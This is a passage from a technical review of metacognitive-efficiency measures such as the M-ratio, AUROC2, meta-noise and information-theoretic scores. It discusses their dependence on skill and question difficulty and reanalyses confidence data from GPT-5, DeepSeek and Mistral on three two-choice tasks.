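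In another test, Moran and Whiting asked one system the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of "yes" answers to predict whether it would be right. The average yes/no answer of all the systems was a better predictor in six of seven cases, and the seventh was almost a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the group's answers gave an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for its own. A system could therefore have raised its self-monitoring score by reporting the group's confidence instead of its own.

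Moran and Whiting found no individual signal, but their method could have missed one, and their findings have limits as evidence about the M-ratio. They asked for confidence before the system had written an answer, while the M-ratio uses confidence in a particular answer. A yes/no reply also discards finer distinctions in confidence, and most of their analysis used a single reply per question. They removed the reference passages from SQuAD and the answer options from MMLU-Pro, which may have left some questions ambiguous.

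Other work supports the idea of shared difficulty. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the difficulty of 524 questions correlated at 0.50 with the systems' average confidence. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. When shown only the question, each model predicted the other's errors about as well as its own.

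Confidence given after answering seems more specific to the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how many of the other three systems solved it, and compared right and wrong answers only on questions of equal difficulty. Their new method, which estimates confidence partly from a system's past record, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.74 for ordinary verbalised confidence. Without this adjustment, verbalised confidence averages about 0.76 on the same nine benchmarks, so difficulty shared with the other systems accounted for little of its score. However, with only three other systems, there are just four levels of difficulty, and questions within a level can still differ a lot in difficulty for the tested system.

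Asking the same question many times holds difficulty fixed. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, testing five systems on mathematics and science questions with four measures of confidence based on token probabilities. In every case, confidence was better at identifying questions the system usually got right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, confidence was close to chance at the second task. The comparison somewhat favours the first task, because Zhou and colleagues averaged confidence over many answers to each question, which removes noise.

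Pooling doesn't always inflate scores much. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a separate program that estimates whether other systems' answers are correct had an AUROC of 0.742 over all questions and 0.726 within questions. Researchers therefore have to check the inflation for each kind of confidence. None of these AI studies calculated an M-ratio, which can rise by a different amount from AUROC, as the table of four systems shows.

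Recognising a hard question is arguably part of self-monitoring, but if every system shares the same sense of difficulty, a pooled score mostly reflects how well that sense matches each system's errors. That match changes with the benchmark and with the system's skill.

### Keeping difficulty constant

Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single difficulty level, or scoring each level separately and averaging the results. Controlling difficulty is fairly easy with striped patterns, because the experimenter can set the contrast. They point out that it is much harder with pictures of faces or objects, some of which are easier to recognise than others. It is also hard with written questions. An experimenter could generate simple tasks of one type, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, but the results might not apply to the varied questions that people ask. Even in a narrow set, different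 questions can mislead different systems.

Analysis within difficulty bands works with existing benchmarks, but it requires choosing whose difficulty defines the bands. Official labels reflect what the benchmark's designers or human test-takers found hard. *Auditing the Judge* warns that its bands are not independent of each system's competence, and its wide range of error rates shows that questions with the same label can differ greatly in difficulty from one system to another. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions separately from the ability of those who answer them. This method needs responses from many solvers, and a single difficulty value per question can't show that a question is unusually hard for one particular system.

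Bands also split an accurate system's few errors into smaller groups. The system in the first example made 187 errors, but only 33 of them in the easy half. Zhang and colleagues weight each band by its number of possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The hard half would get 77% of the weight in the first example, and 90% for the strong system with 99% and 90% accuracy. A comparison of two systems should use the same weights for both, although this makes the result less precise when one band has few errors.

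Another approach is to give the stronger system harder questions until the two accuracies match. This removes the need to correct for skill, but the experimenter has to match the spread of difficulty as well as the average. A system with an 81.2% chance of answering each question correctly has the same overall accuracy as the system in the first example. If it also gave high confidence to half of the questions and low confidence to the other half, its M-ratio would be 0 instead of 0.97.

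How the questions are chosen can also bias the score. Suppose an ideal observer with d′ = 3 gets 933 of 1,000 equally hard questions right. To match its accuracy to another system's 69.1%, an experimenter keeps all 67 wrong answers and a random 150 of the right ones. The measured d′ falls to 1. The shares of right answers and of wrong answers given with high confidence do not change, so meta-d′ is still 3. The M-ratio therefore rises from 1 to 3, although the observer's monitoring has not changed.

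The mistake was to use the same answers to choose the questions and to score the system. If the observer answered those 217 questions again, it would get about 93% right, because its errors were due to chance, not harder questions. Guggenmos avoided a related problem by calculating d′ and the efficiency score from separate halves of each person's trials. For AI systems, an experimenter could choose the questions using one set of answers and score the system on a new set of answers to the same questions.

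Fresh answers don't help if the system makes the same mistakes every time. The new set would still contain all the old errors and only some of the old successes, and the M-ratio would still be 3. It is safer to choose questions using information from outside the tested system. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used other systems' success rates to set their difficulty bands. The choice should also be final before scoring begins. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* selected its final questions partly by how systems had answered them, so it treats the confidence intervals on that set as only descriptive. It also warns that such selection can change the mix of difficulty.

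Adaptive tests, which adjust the difficulty as they go, also mix easier and harder questions. The staircase in Rahnev and Fleming's data settles where a person has about a 50% chance of getting two answers in a row right, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 71% (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). The difficulty keeps moving up and down around that level. The same would happen in an adaptive test for AI systems if right answers led to harder questions and wrong answers to easier ones. Two systems could both finish at 71% accuracy, but the one whose questions varied more in difficulty would have the more inflated self-monitoring score.

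Smaller steps reduce the problem. Researchers can also measure how much the difficulty varied and adjust for it statistically, but Rahnev and Fleming doubt that a simple regression would remove all the inflation. When two people's accuracies differ somewhat at a fixed difficulty level, they suggest that correcting with the M-ratio may be better than using a staircase. That correction still has the biases described earlier when AI systems differ greatly in skill, so both methods are imperfect. Researchers could also use measures that fit several difficulty levels at once.

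## Other measures of metacognitive efficiency

The M-ratio has many alternatives, which differ mainly in what they compare a system's ratings with. Some use the score signal detection theory predicts, some fit an explicit confidence model, and some use the information a rating carries. Unlike the M-ratio, several can handle mixed difficulty or more than two possible answers. But nobody has shown, outside simulations, that any of them gives equal scores to systems that monitor themselves equally well but differ greatly in skill.

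### Dividing by the expected score

Rahnev's ratios extend the M-ratio's correction to other measures of metacognitive sensitivity. For AUROC2, the formula is

AUROC2 ratio = observed AUROC2 / expected AUROC2

The prediction requires d′, the response criterion and the confidence criteria. Rahnev places each confidence criterion by treating it as a response criterion and applying the usual formula for c to the hit and false-alarm rates at that point. The areas under the two curves then give the expected rates. This method avoids searching for a best-fitting meta-d′, but it still assumes two possible answers and, in Rahnev's version, curves of equal spread.

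Useless ratings give an AUROC2 of 0.5 instead of 0, a problem that meta-d′ does not have. The table below shows the effect when confidence is rated as either high or low. The random raters give high confidence to half of their answers, and the others give it when their evidence is more than one standard deviation from a neutral response criterion.

| How the ratings arise | M-ratio | AUROC2 ratio at d′ = 1 | AUROC2 ratio at d′ = 3 |
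|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redrawn evidence, half as informative | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| At random | 0 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The weaker random rater gets the better score, although neither monitors itself. Subtracting 0.5 from both AUROC2 values before dividing mostly solves this problem. Both random raters then score 0, and the two in the middle row score about 0.51 and 0.55. The problem may partly explain why the AUROC2 ratio depended on skill more than Rahnev's other ratios did.

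The ratios based on correlations don't have this problem, because a correlation is 0 for random ratings. Of the five, the rank-correlation ratio depended least on skill, and recoding people's ratings to be higher or lower changed it by only 0.001 standard deviations on average. Like the M-ratio, though, it becomes unstable when performance is near chance, because its denominator approaches 0. Its agreement between days was also lower, at 0.30 for 400 trials compared with 0.42 for the M-ratio. Rahnev sees no strong reason to switch to it.

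Rahnev also tested whether favouring one answer affects the measures. Ten people judged the tilt of a pattern while the rewards and the frequencies of the two answers varied. Their response criteria moved a lot, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly. With only ten people and a two-point confidence scale, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Estimating the noise in confidence ratings

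Another approach is to estimate metacognitive noise directly. Meta-noise is a parameter of the lognormal model that Shekhar and Rahnev fitted to people's ratings. In this model, the distance between the response criterion and a confidence criterion varies from question to question:

distance on this question = usual distance × exp(σ × ε)

Here ε is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution and σ is the meta-noise. An ideal observer has a meta-noise of 0, so lower is better. The two observers in the earlier example, with M-ratios of 0.90 and 0.76, both had a σ of 0.5 and differed only in how readily they gave high ratings. A successful fit of this model would therefore give them the same score. Stretching the whole evidence axis doesn't change σ either, because the noise multiplies the distance.

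Meta-uncertainty comes from a model by Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2022) in which an observer divides the strength of the evidence by an estimate of how noisy that evidence is. The estimate varies from trial to trial, and meta-uncertainty measures how much.

The table gives Rahnev's results for both parameters. Precision is the average drop in a score, measured in standard deviations, after Rahnev deliberately corrupted a few percent of the ratings.

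| | M-ratio | Meta-noise | Meta-uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Change from hard to easy trials (Cohen's d) | −0.18 | −0.29 | +0.06 |
| Change from low to high recoded ratings (Cohen's d) | +0.27 | −0.21 | +0.27 |
| Agreement between days, 400 trials | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Meta-uncertainty depends least on skill, but it is the least precise measure. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of trials, it would need about three times as many trials to be as precise as the others. Its weak dependence on skill may partly reflect this imprecision.

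Easier trials made people look slightly worse on the M-ratio but slightly better on meta-noise, where a lower value means better monitoring. Meta-noise therefore seems a better check on the effect of skill than meta-uncertainty, which Rahnev suggests because its value rose while the other two fell. Higher meta-uncertainty means worse monitoring, so easier trials made people look worse on that measure too. If a stronger AI system did worse than a weaker one on both the M-ratio and meta-noise, the biases seen in people could not easily explain both results.

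The two noise parameters were only weakly correlated across people, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.15 in Rahnev's three datasets. This is surprising because the two ideas are hard to tell apart at a single difficulty level. An observer that overestimates its own noise by 50% needs 50% stronger evidence to report high confidence, just as if its confidence criterion had moved outwards. The imprecision of meta-uncertainty may partly explain the weak correlation.

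Both models can also fit several difficulty levels at once, with a separate d′ for each level and one noise parameter for all levels. This avoids the inflation caused by pooling easy and hard questions, but it requires custom programming. For a benchmark, the researcher would also have to know which questions are equally hard for the system being tested.

### What a confidence model can and cannot recover

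Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, offers a more flexible model. The observer turns the strength of its evidence, |y|, into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = tanh(π|y| / (2√3 × σₛ))

Here σₛ is the noise in the evidence, and the formula gives the confidence that a well-calibrated observer should have. Metacognitive noise distorts either the evidence before this calculation (the "noisy-readout" version) or the confidence after it (the "noisy-report" version). The program estimates σₛ from the answers alone, then the metacognitive noise from the ratings.

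Guggenmos simulated observers with five levels of metacognitive noise and a wide range of skill. The M-ratio changed with skill, as in the earlier simulations. The fitted noise parameter stayed close to its true value at almost every skill level, except in the noisy-readout version when metacognitive noise was very high and the evidence had very little noise. These conditions correspond to a highly accurate system with crude self-monitoring, which is one of the most important cases to measure correctly when comparing AI systems.

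The model could also help determine whether a system loses evidence or just uses its confidence scale erratically, which the M-ratio does not show. In the simulations, comparing the fit of the model's two versions usually identified the correct one. The comparison was less reliable when the evidence was noisy and metacognitive noise was low, as in a weak system that monitors itself well.

These simulations have the same limitation as Fleming's test of HMeta-d, because the fitted model also generated the data. For real ratings, the researcher has to choose a model, which is difficult. Guggenmos fitted ten versions to the 20 people in Shekhar and Rahnev's experiment. Most versions performed about equally well on average, but seven were the best fit for at least one person. The noise parameter of the version chosen for closer study correlated with the M-ratio at only −0.48, compared with −0.97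 and −0.91 in simulations where skill was constant.

This makes it hard to compare AI systems. If one confidence model fits system A best and another fits system B, the two models' noise parameters measure different things. Using the same model for both makes the numbers comparable in form, but the model may suit one system much better than the other. The smooth noise distributions in these models also fit poorly when a system gives the same three confidence ratings for most of its answers. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty cannot go below 0, so they cannot represent a system that finds useful new evidence after answering, whereas the M-ratio can at least exceed 1 in that case.

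Rahnev nevertheless thinks that measures based on confidence models should eventually replace the M-ratio, because their assumptions are explicit. A researcher can check whether the lognormal model fits a system's ratings.

### Measuring confidence in bits

Information theory offers a way to avoid assuming any confidence model. Peter Dayan, in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, measures how much a rating reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. If a is the accuracy, the uncertainty before seeing the rating is the entropy

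H(a) = −a × log₂(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

It is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0 at 100%. The information is the entropy of correctness minus the average entropy that remains once the rating is known:

information = H(a) − Σ P(rating) × H(accuracy at that rating)

Dayan's example uses one person's judgements of high-contrast patterns. The person got 855 of 998 right, so the entropy of their accuracy was 0.593 bits. Of the 420 answers given with high confidence, 415 were right, leaving an entropy of 0.093 bits. Of the other 578, 440 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. Weighted by the number of answers, these average about 0.499 bits, so the ratings carried 0.094 bits of information about whether the answers were right.

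The calculation needs only ratings and a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, so it also works for open questions, where Cacioli used an information measure instead of the M-ratio. Finer ratings can raise the measured information. When Dayan divided the nearly continuous ratings from Shekhar and Rahnev's experiment into more levels, the information kept rising, on average, up to ten levels. Meta-d′ does not increase just because ratings are finer, so an AI system that writes only 90, 95 and 100 could score lower on information without scoring lower on meta-d′.

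Information-theoretic measures, however, don't depend on what the ratings mean. A system that rated its right answers 1 and its wrong ones 5 would get a perfect score, although a user who trusted the ratings would always be misled. Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* that these measures capture only a "potential for metacognition". Reporting AUROC2 as well would show that the ratings were reversed.

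### Three yardsticks for the same information

The number of bits depends heavily on skill, so researchers divide it by another quantity. Dayan proposes two ways to do this, and Meyen and colleagues add a third. The table applies all three to the two ideal observers and the wasteful one from the M-ratio explanation, each using a high/low scale.

| | Weaker, ideal | Stronger, ideal | Stronger, wasteful |
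|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Entropy of correctness (bits) | 0.891 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Information in the ratings (bits) | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Divided by the entropy of correctness | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Divided by an ideal observer's information | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Relative metainformation | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Dividing the information in the ratings by the entropy of correctness gives the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the ratings remove. This does not correct for skill, because the stronger observer scores six times as high as the weaker one although both monitor themselves perfectly. On a continuous rating scale, the stronger observer scores 0.32 and the weaker one 0.06. The stronger observer's ratings carry more information, and its entropy is lower because it makes fewer errors, so the division widens the gap.

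Dayan proposed this version mainly for cases where the rating draws on much better evidence than the answer. In one simulation, an observer with d′ = 1 received excellent new evidence after answering. Its ratings carried 12 times as much information as an ideal observer's, which is hard to interpret as an efficiency. Dividing by the entropy instead gave 0.7, meaning the ratings removed 70% of the uncertainty.

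The other division compares the system with an ideal observer of the same d′. It gives both ideal observers a score of 1, and its score for some imperfect monitors barely changes with d′. If the ratings come from redrawn evidence that is half as informative, so that the M-ratio is 0.5, the score is 0.26 at d′ = 1 and 0.27 at d′ = 3. These scores are lower than the M-ratio because information falls roughly with the square of the M-ratio in these examples, so a score of 0.26 does not mean worse monitoring than an M-ratio of 0.5.

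The ideal observer has to use the same rating scale as the observer being scored. Dayan's standard version assumes infinitely fine ratings. Our two ideal observers would score only 0.70 and 0.74 under it, because their high/low scale discards some of their evidence. This version also brings back the assumptions that using information theory was meant to avoid. It needs a d′, and therefore a two-way choice, and it predicts the ideal ratings from two bell curves of equal spread.

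Meyen and colleagues' relative metainformation compares the ratings with the most informative ones possible at a given accuracy. For two equally common answers, the formula is

relative metainformation = information / [H(a) − 2 × (1 − a)]

A system scores the maximum of 1, at any accuracy above chance and below 100%, if on each question it either knows the answer or guesses blindly and its ratings show which. A system whose ratings carry no information about correctness scores 0.

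The choice of measure can completely change the conclusion. In one of Meyen and colleagues' examples, a made-up participant gets 70% of 400 answers right, and the confidence ratings carry 0.14 bits of information about which answers are right. The M-ratio is 1.8, far better than ideal, but the relative metainformation is 0.50, half of what is possible. The M-ratio assumes that the strength of evidence varies by degree, with many answers neither certain nor pure guesses. The participant's ratings are closer to those of someone who either knows or guesses, so they separate right from wrong answers better than the M-ratio's assumed bell curves allow.

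The conference abstract *How to Interpret Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition?* (Meyen, Göppert and Franz) says that relative metainformation separates skill from self-monitoring. The measure does range from 0 to 1 at every skill level, but that doesn't make its scores fair. Our two ideal observers score 0.13 and 0.38, or 0.19 and 0.52 on a continuous scale. The longer paper acknowledges that the score rises with skill when the evidence follows bell curves, and advises readers to consider accuracy as well. If AI systems usually either know a fact or guess, relative metainformation may suit them better than the M-ratio. If their evidence is graded, it will favour the stronger system.

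Relative metainformation does predict one practical benefit of good confidence ratings, which is more accurate group decisions. Meyen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of three independent judges, each 70% accurate, who combine their answers and give more weight to the confident ones. The group would be 78.4% accurate if each judge's score were 0 and 89.2% accurate if it were 1. If the judges' evidence came from bell curves, the group would be 82% accurate. The measure also extends to more than two options, but each system must then give a probability for every option, not just the one it chose.

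### Information measures on real data

In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, Fitousi (2025) tried several information measures on people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. One group of 70 took a fairly easy test (average d′ of 2.51) and another 70 took a harder one (1.01). All the measures correlated with each other and with the M-ratio, at 0.53 or above in the first group and at about 0.68 or above in the second. Fitousi concludes that they measure the same ability.

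The correlations don't show that the measures are independent of skill, though. Each person's scores all came from the same answers and ratings, so differences in skill and chance variation could affect several scores together. Two of the measures also rank the groups' self-monitoring in opposite order. Ratings carried 0.22 bits of information about the combination of face pair and answer in the easy test and 0.37 in the hard one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the ratings of right answers differ from those of wrong ones, was 1.54 bits in the easy test and 1.11 in the hard one. For our two ideal observers, this divergence would be 0.19 and 1.75 bits, so it corrects for skill no better than AUROC2 does.

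In a signed review of the paper, Guggenmos pointed out that the measures changed with d′ in Fitousi's own simulation, and that having no parameters to fit does not prevent this. Fitousi agreed, and the published paper treats independence from skill as an open question. Guggenmos also questioned the average M-ratios of 1.44 and 2.83, which are very high for people. Fitousi attributes the 2.83 to the small number of trials.

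Fitousi also proposes a version for tasks with several possible answers. It measures the information that the answer shares with the question and rating together. This version should not be used to compare self-monitoring, because it includes the link between question and answer, which reflects only skill. A system with d′ = 3 that gave every answer the same rating would score 0.65 bits on a two-choice task, although its ratings would carry no information. Dayan's simpler measure gives 0 here, and it already works with any number of options if answers are scored only as right or wrong.

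In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen plan to compare the information measures directly with the older ones, using the same tests that Rahnev used for the other 17. Their abstract contains no results.

### Upward bias in small samples

Information estimates are too high on average when there are few questions. Suppose a system rates its answers at random on a five-point scale. By chance, its right and wrong answers will still get slightly different ratings. Estimated information cannot be negative, so these differences never cancel out and always look like information. For ratings with no real information, the average error is approximately

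bias ≈ (number of rating levels − 1) / (2 × number of questions × ln 2)

This bias is 0.029 bits for 100 questions and five levels, more than half of what an ideal observer with d′ = 1 would transmit. With 1,000 questions, it is only 0.003 bits. But dividing by the entropy of correctness makes the same 0.003 bits count for more in an accurate system. It adds about 0.003 to the score of a system with 70% accuracy and 0.036 at 99% accuracy, so random ratings would seem more informative in the stronger system.

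Dayan corrects for the bias by randomly reassigning the ratings among the answers. This removes any real link between ratings and correctness but preserves the number of errors and how often each rating is used, so any information that remains is due to chance. Dayan averages this remaining information over many shuffles to estimate the bias, then subtracts the estimate from the original score.

Shuffling estimates the bias for ratings that carry no information, which may differ from the bias for informative ratings. Meyen and colleagues therefore treat the observed shares as the true ones, simulate perhaps 1,000 new datasets from them, and subtract from the original score the amount by which the average simulated score exceeds it. Both methods can produce slightly negative scores, and neither removes all the bias.

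### A method designed for AI systems

Wang and colleagues' (2025) method, Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, turns multiple-choice questions into two-way choices and is meant to separate an AI system's self-monitoring from its skill. But its score is closely related to the M-ratio, so it should have the same problems with fixed metacognitive noise and questions of mixed difficulty.

The method needs to be tested the way Guggenmos tested the M-ratio, on simulated systems with the same metacognitive noise but different skill. Testing it on real systems of different accuracy cannot settle whether it works, because nobody knows how well those systems monitor themselves.

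### The measures compared

The table summarises how the main measures behave. "Bell-curve evidence" means the two curves of equal spread from signal detection theory.

| Measure | Effect of higher skill | Effect of scale use | Number of questions | Question format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | Rises steeply | Usually higher with more levels; depends on where the levels divide | Precision depends mostly on the number of errors | Any answer that can be graded |
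| M-ratio | Falls slightly in people; can fall steeply if the noise has a fixed size | Slightly higher with high ratings | Unstable near chance; few errors near the ceiling | Two-way choice |
| AUROC2 ratio | Falls, partly because useless ratings score 0.5 | Little effect from high ratings | Stable near chance, but says little there | Two-way choice |
| Rank-correlation ratio | Falls very slightly in people | Almost no effect from high ratings | Unstable near chance | Two-way choice |
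| Meta-noise | Slightly better score in people | Slightly better score with high ratings | About as precise as the M-ratio | Two-way choice; can combine difficulty levels |
| Meta-uncertainty | Almost no effect in people | Slightly worse score with high ratings | Needs about three times as many as meta-noise | Two-way choice; can combine difficulty levels |
| Guggenmos's noise parameter | Nearly constant in simulations, except with very clean evidence and crude ratings | Can estimate over- and underconfidence separately; works best with continuous ratings | Recovered well from 500 simulated trials | Two-way choice; can combine difficulty levels |
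| Information divided by entropy | Rises steeply with bell-curve evidence | Higher with more levels; ignores their order | Too high in small samples | Any answer that can be graded |
| Information divided by an ideal observer's | Constant for ideal observers and nearly so in the half-informative example | Needs an ideal observer with the same scale; ignores the order of levels | Too high in small samples; unstable near chance | Two-way choice |
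| Relative metainformation | Rises with bell-curve evidence; constant for systems that either know or guess | Higher with more levels; ignores their order | Too high in small samples | A fixed set of options |

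## Testing a difference between AI systems of unequal skill

No measure is certain to be independent of skill, so a researcher who finds a gap in self-monitoring between two AI systems has to ask whether their difference in skill could have produced it. Servajean and Servajean, for example, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, and GPT-5 was far more skilled than the other two systems on one task. Stronger systems have since appeared, so the scores matter less here than how to interpret them.

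### Three systems on three tasks

The systems judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". About half of the sentences in the last task were missing one. Each system received every sentence in a new conversation and gave both its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in response to the same prompt. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, at its default "medium" setting, while DeepSeek ran in non-thinking mode.

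Each estimate uses 20,000 trials for the sentiment task, where all three systems were very accurate, and 10,000 for the other two tasks. Servajean and Servajean chose the larger number after fitting simulated data with a d′ of 3.2 and a meta-d′ of 3. They fitted each system separately with Fleming's program HMeta-d, so the program did not pull the systems' scores towards each other. It estimated d′ together with the M-ratio, so the intervals below allow for error in both.

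| Task | System | d′ | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.89) | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 (0.66 to 0.73) | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.93) | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 (0.81 to 0.92) | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.72) | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.84) | 0.67 |
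| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 (0.78 to 0.88) | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.79) | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 (0.58 to 0.81) | 0.55 |

With this many trials, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Servajean and Servajean also defined a band of differences too small to matter. For AUROC2, the band is ±0.05. For M-ratios, it is ±0.05 on the difference between their logarithms, so one M-ratio can be up to about 5% larger than the other. They call a difference practically significant if its whole 95% interval lies outside the band, negligible if the whole interval lies inside, and inconclusive otherwise.

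For an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, lowering the M-ratio by 5% changes AUROC2 by only about 0.012 on a fine confidence scale, so the AUROC2 band allows differences about four times as large as the M-ratio band does. This mismatch alone can make a gap between two systems "negligible" on one measure and "significant" on the other.

Across the nine combinations of system and task, AUROC2 closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9, but the M-ratio did not. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's M-ratios didn't differ significantly from one task to another, although their d′ did. Mistral's M-ratio was significantly higher on sentiment than on the other two tasks.

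AUROC2 varied so much partly because of skill and partly because of how the systems used the confidence scale. They used the whole scale only on the sentiment task, and on the missing-word task Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. If Mistral had a neutral response criterion and the same confidence cut-off for both answers, its meta-d′ of 0.86 and AUROC2 of 0.55 imply that it gave nearly nine tenths of its answers the same rating.

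### When the stronger system also has the higher M-ratio

On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ of 2.84 corresponds to about 92% accuracy, compared with about 73% for the other two systems. Its M-ratio was also 0.12 and 0.13 higher than theirs. Servajean and Servajean found it inconclusive whether these differences were large enough to matter in practice. From the intervals in the table, GPT-5's M-ratio was between 2% and 34% higher than DeepSeek's, which overlaps the 5% band. If the estimates stayed the same, testing about 15,000 sentences per system instead of 10,000 would move the whole interval outside the band. The comparison with Mistral would need about 21,000, because Mistral's M-ratio is less certain.

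Testing more sentences would not show whether GPT-5's 0.12 advantage in M-ratio comes from its greater skill. In people, the M-ratio falls by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. If the same slope applied to AI systems, GPT-5's 1.6-unit lead in d′ would lower its M-ratio by about 0.13, and its advantage at equal skill would be about 0.25. The difference in skill would then hide part of GPT-5's advantage rather than create it.

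But the human slope may not apply to these systems. Even for people it is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.03, so the slope could be anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.14, and the effect for this pair of systems anywhere from 0.03 to 0.22. The slope also assumes a linear relationship, whereas the M-ratio peaked at a d′ of about 2 in Guggenmos's simulation. GPT-5 is above that peak and the other two systems are below it, so the bias could favour GPT-5.

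The study's other results don't show the human pattern either. DeepSeek's d′ was 2 units higher on sentiment than on the missing-word task, so the slope predicts an M-ratio 0.16 lower. It was only 0.01 lower, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the predicted and actual drops. Mistral's M-ratio was 0.20 higher on sentiment, although the slope predicts a decrease. The two tasks differ in more than difficulty, so the way the systems monitor themselves may also have changed.

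GPT-5's higher skill may also come partly from reasoning before it answered, which DeepSeek did not do. Reasoning could both improve the answer and provide new information about whether it is right. GPT-5's higher M-ratio would then reflect better self-monitoring, but the cause might be the reasoning setting rather than a lasting difference between the systems. Running DeepSeek in its thinking mode, or GPT-5 with less reasoning, would help separate these explanations.

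Even d′ depends on the prompt. In a second series of experiments, without confidence ratings, Servajean and Servajean warned the systems that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ with one of these warnings differed by 41% from its d′ with no warning. The opposite warning also moved the response criterion a long way but didn't significantly change d′, so curves of unequal spread, which can make measured d′ change when the criterion moves, don't explain the difference well. GPT-5 may instead have approached the task differently. A comparison that used only one prompt could therefore give the wrong estimate of how much the systems differ in skill, and so of how much to correct for it.

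### When AUROC2 and the M-ratio disagree

Servajean and Servajean also compare DeepSeek on sentiment with Mistral on speech or writing. DeepSeek has the higher AUROC2 (0.80 against 0.67), but Mistral has the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69). Both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean conclude that Mistral's AUROC2 is lower because its d′ is lower (2.30 against 3.24).

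That explains only part of the gap. With a neutral response criterion and a fine confidence scale, ideal observers with the same meta-d′ values as these two systems would have AUROC2 scores of about 0.83 and 0.77, a gap of 0.06. The measured gap was 0.14. The rest probably comes mostly from how the systems used the scale, since their ratings covered all five levels only on the sentiment task. Mistral's lower skill and coarser ratings therefore both reduced its AUROC2.

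The M-ratio evidence for the disagreement is also weaker than it first appears. Mistral's M-ratio was between about 1% and 22% higher than DeepSeek's, a range that also overlaps the 5% band. The table contains two clearer examples. GPT-5 on speech or writing had a lower AUROC2 than DeepSeek on sentiment (0.73 against 0.80) but a much higher M-ratio (0.87 against 0.69). GPT-5 on the missing-word task shows the same reversal, with an AUROC2 of 0.77 and an M-ratio of 0.83. In both comparisons, the 95% intervals do not overlap on either measure, and they are well separated on the M-ratio.

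All of these examples compare different systems on different tasks, but someone choosing a system usually needs to compare systems on the same task. Within each task, AUROC2 and M-ratio rank the three systems in the same order, except that M-ratio places Mistral above GPT-5 on sentiment, by a difference that was not statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that differences in d′ don't seem to explain the AUROC2 gaps between systems on the same task. Their study therefore gives strong evidence that AUROC2 can mislead when skill varies between tasks, but no clear case of it ranking two systems wrongly on the same task.

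### A check by simulation

A researcher can test directly whether unequal skill could have produced a gap in M-ratio. The check below is a proposal, put together here from published methods:

1. Estimate each system's d′ and response criterion from its answers.
2. Choose a confidence model and find the amount of metacognitive noise that reproduces the weaker system's M-ratio.
3. Give the stronger system the same noise, and set its confidence criteria so that it uses each rating as often as the real system does.
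4. Simulate both systems with the real number of trials and the real confidence scale, fit the M-ratios with the program used for the real data, and record the gap. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times.
5. Start again with noise that matches the stronger system, then with other confidence models.

The simulated systems have equal metacognitive noise, so any gap between them comes from skill, scale use or chance. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the simulated gaps under every plausible confidence model, those three are unlikely to explain it.

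Most of the tools for this test already exist. Guggenmos published a method for simulating observers with equal noise and different skill. Fleming's program includes a function that generates ratings for any chosen d′ and meta-d′. Because the function always follows the meta-d′ equations, it can show how much scores vary by chance but not what happens when another confidence model is correct. Shekhar (2023) can guide the choice of confidence models. Lognormal noise fitted people's ratings best in two of three large perception experiments, and a positive-evidence model, in which confidence depends on the evidence for the chosen answer, fitted best in the third. A model combining lognormal noise with a sense of how clear the stimulus was fitted better than either across all three. These models may not suit AI systems, so the researcher should first check which ones can reproduce each system's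 ratings.

The table below applies a simplified version to GPT-5 and DeepSeek on the missing-word task. It ignores chance, uses only high and low ratings, and gives both systems a neutral response criterion. Each row sets the noise so that DeepSeek has its measured M-ratio of 0.71. Both systems give a high rating when the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the response criterion. In the row for noise in the reported probability, they instead give a high rating when they report more than a 78% chance of being right, which for DeepSeek corresponds to the same amount of evidence.

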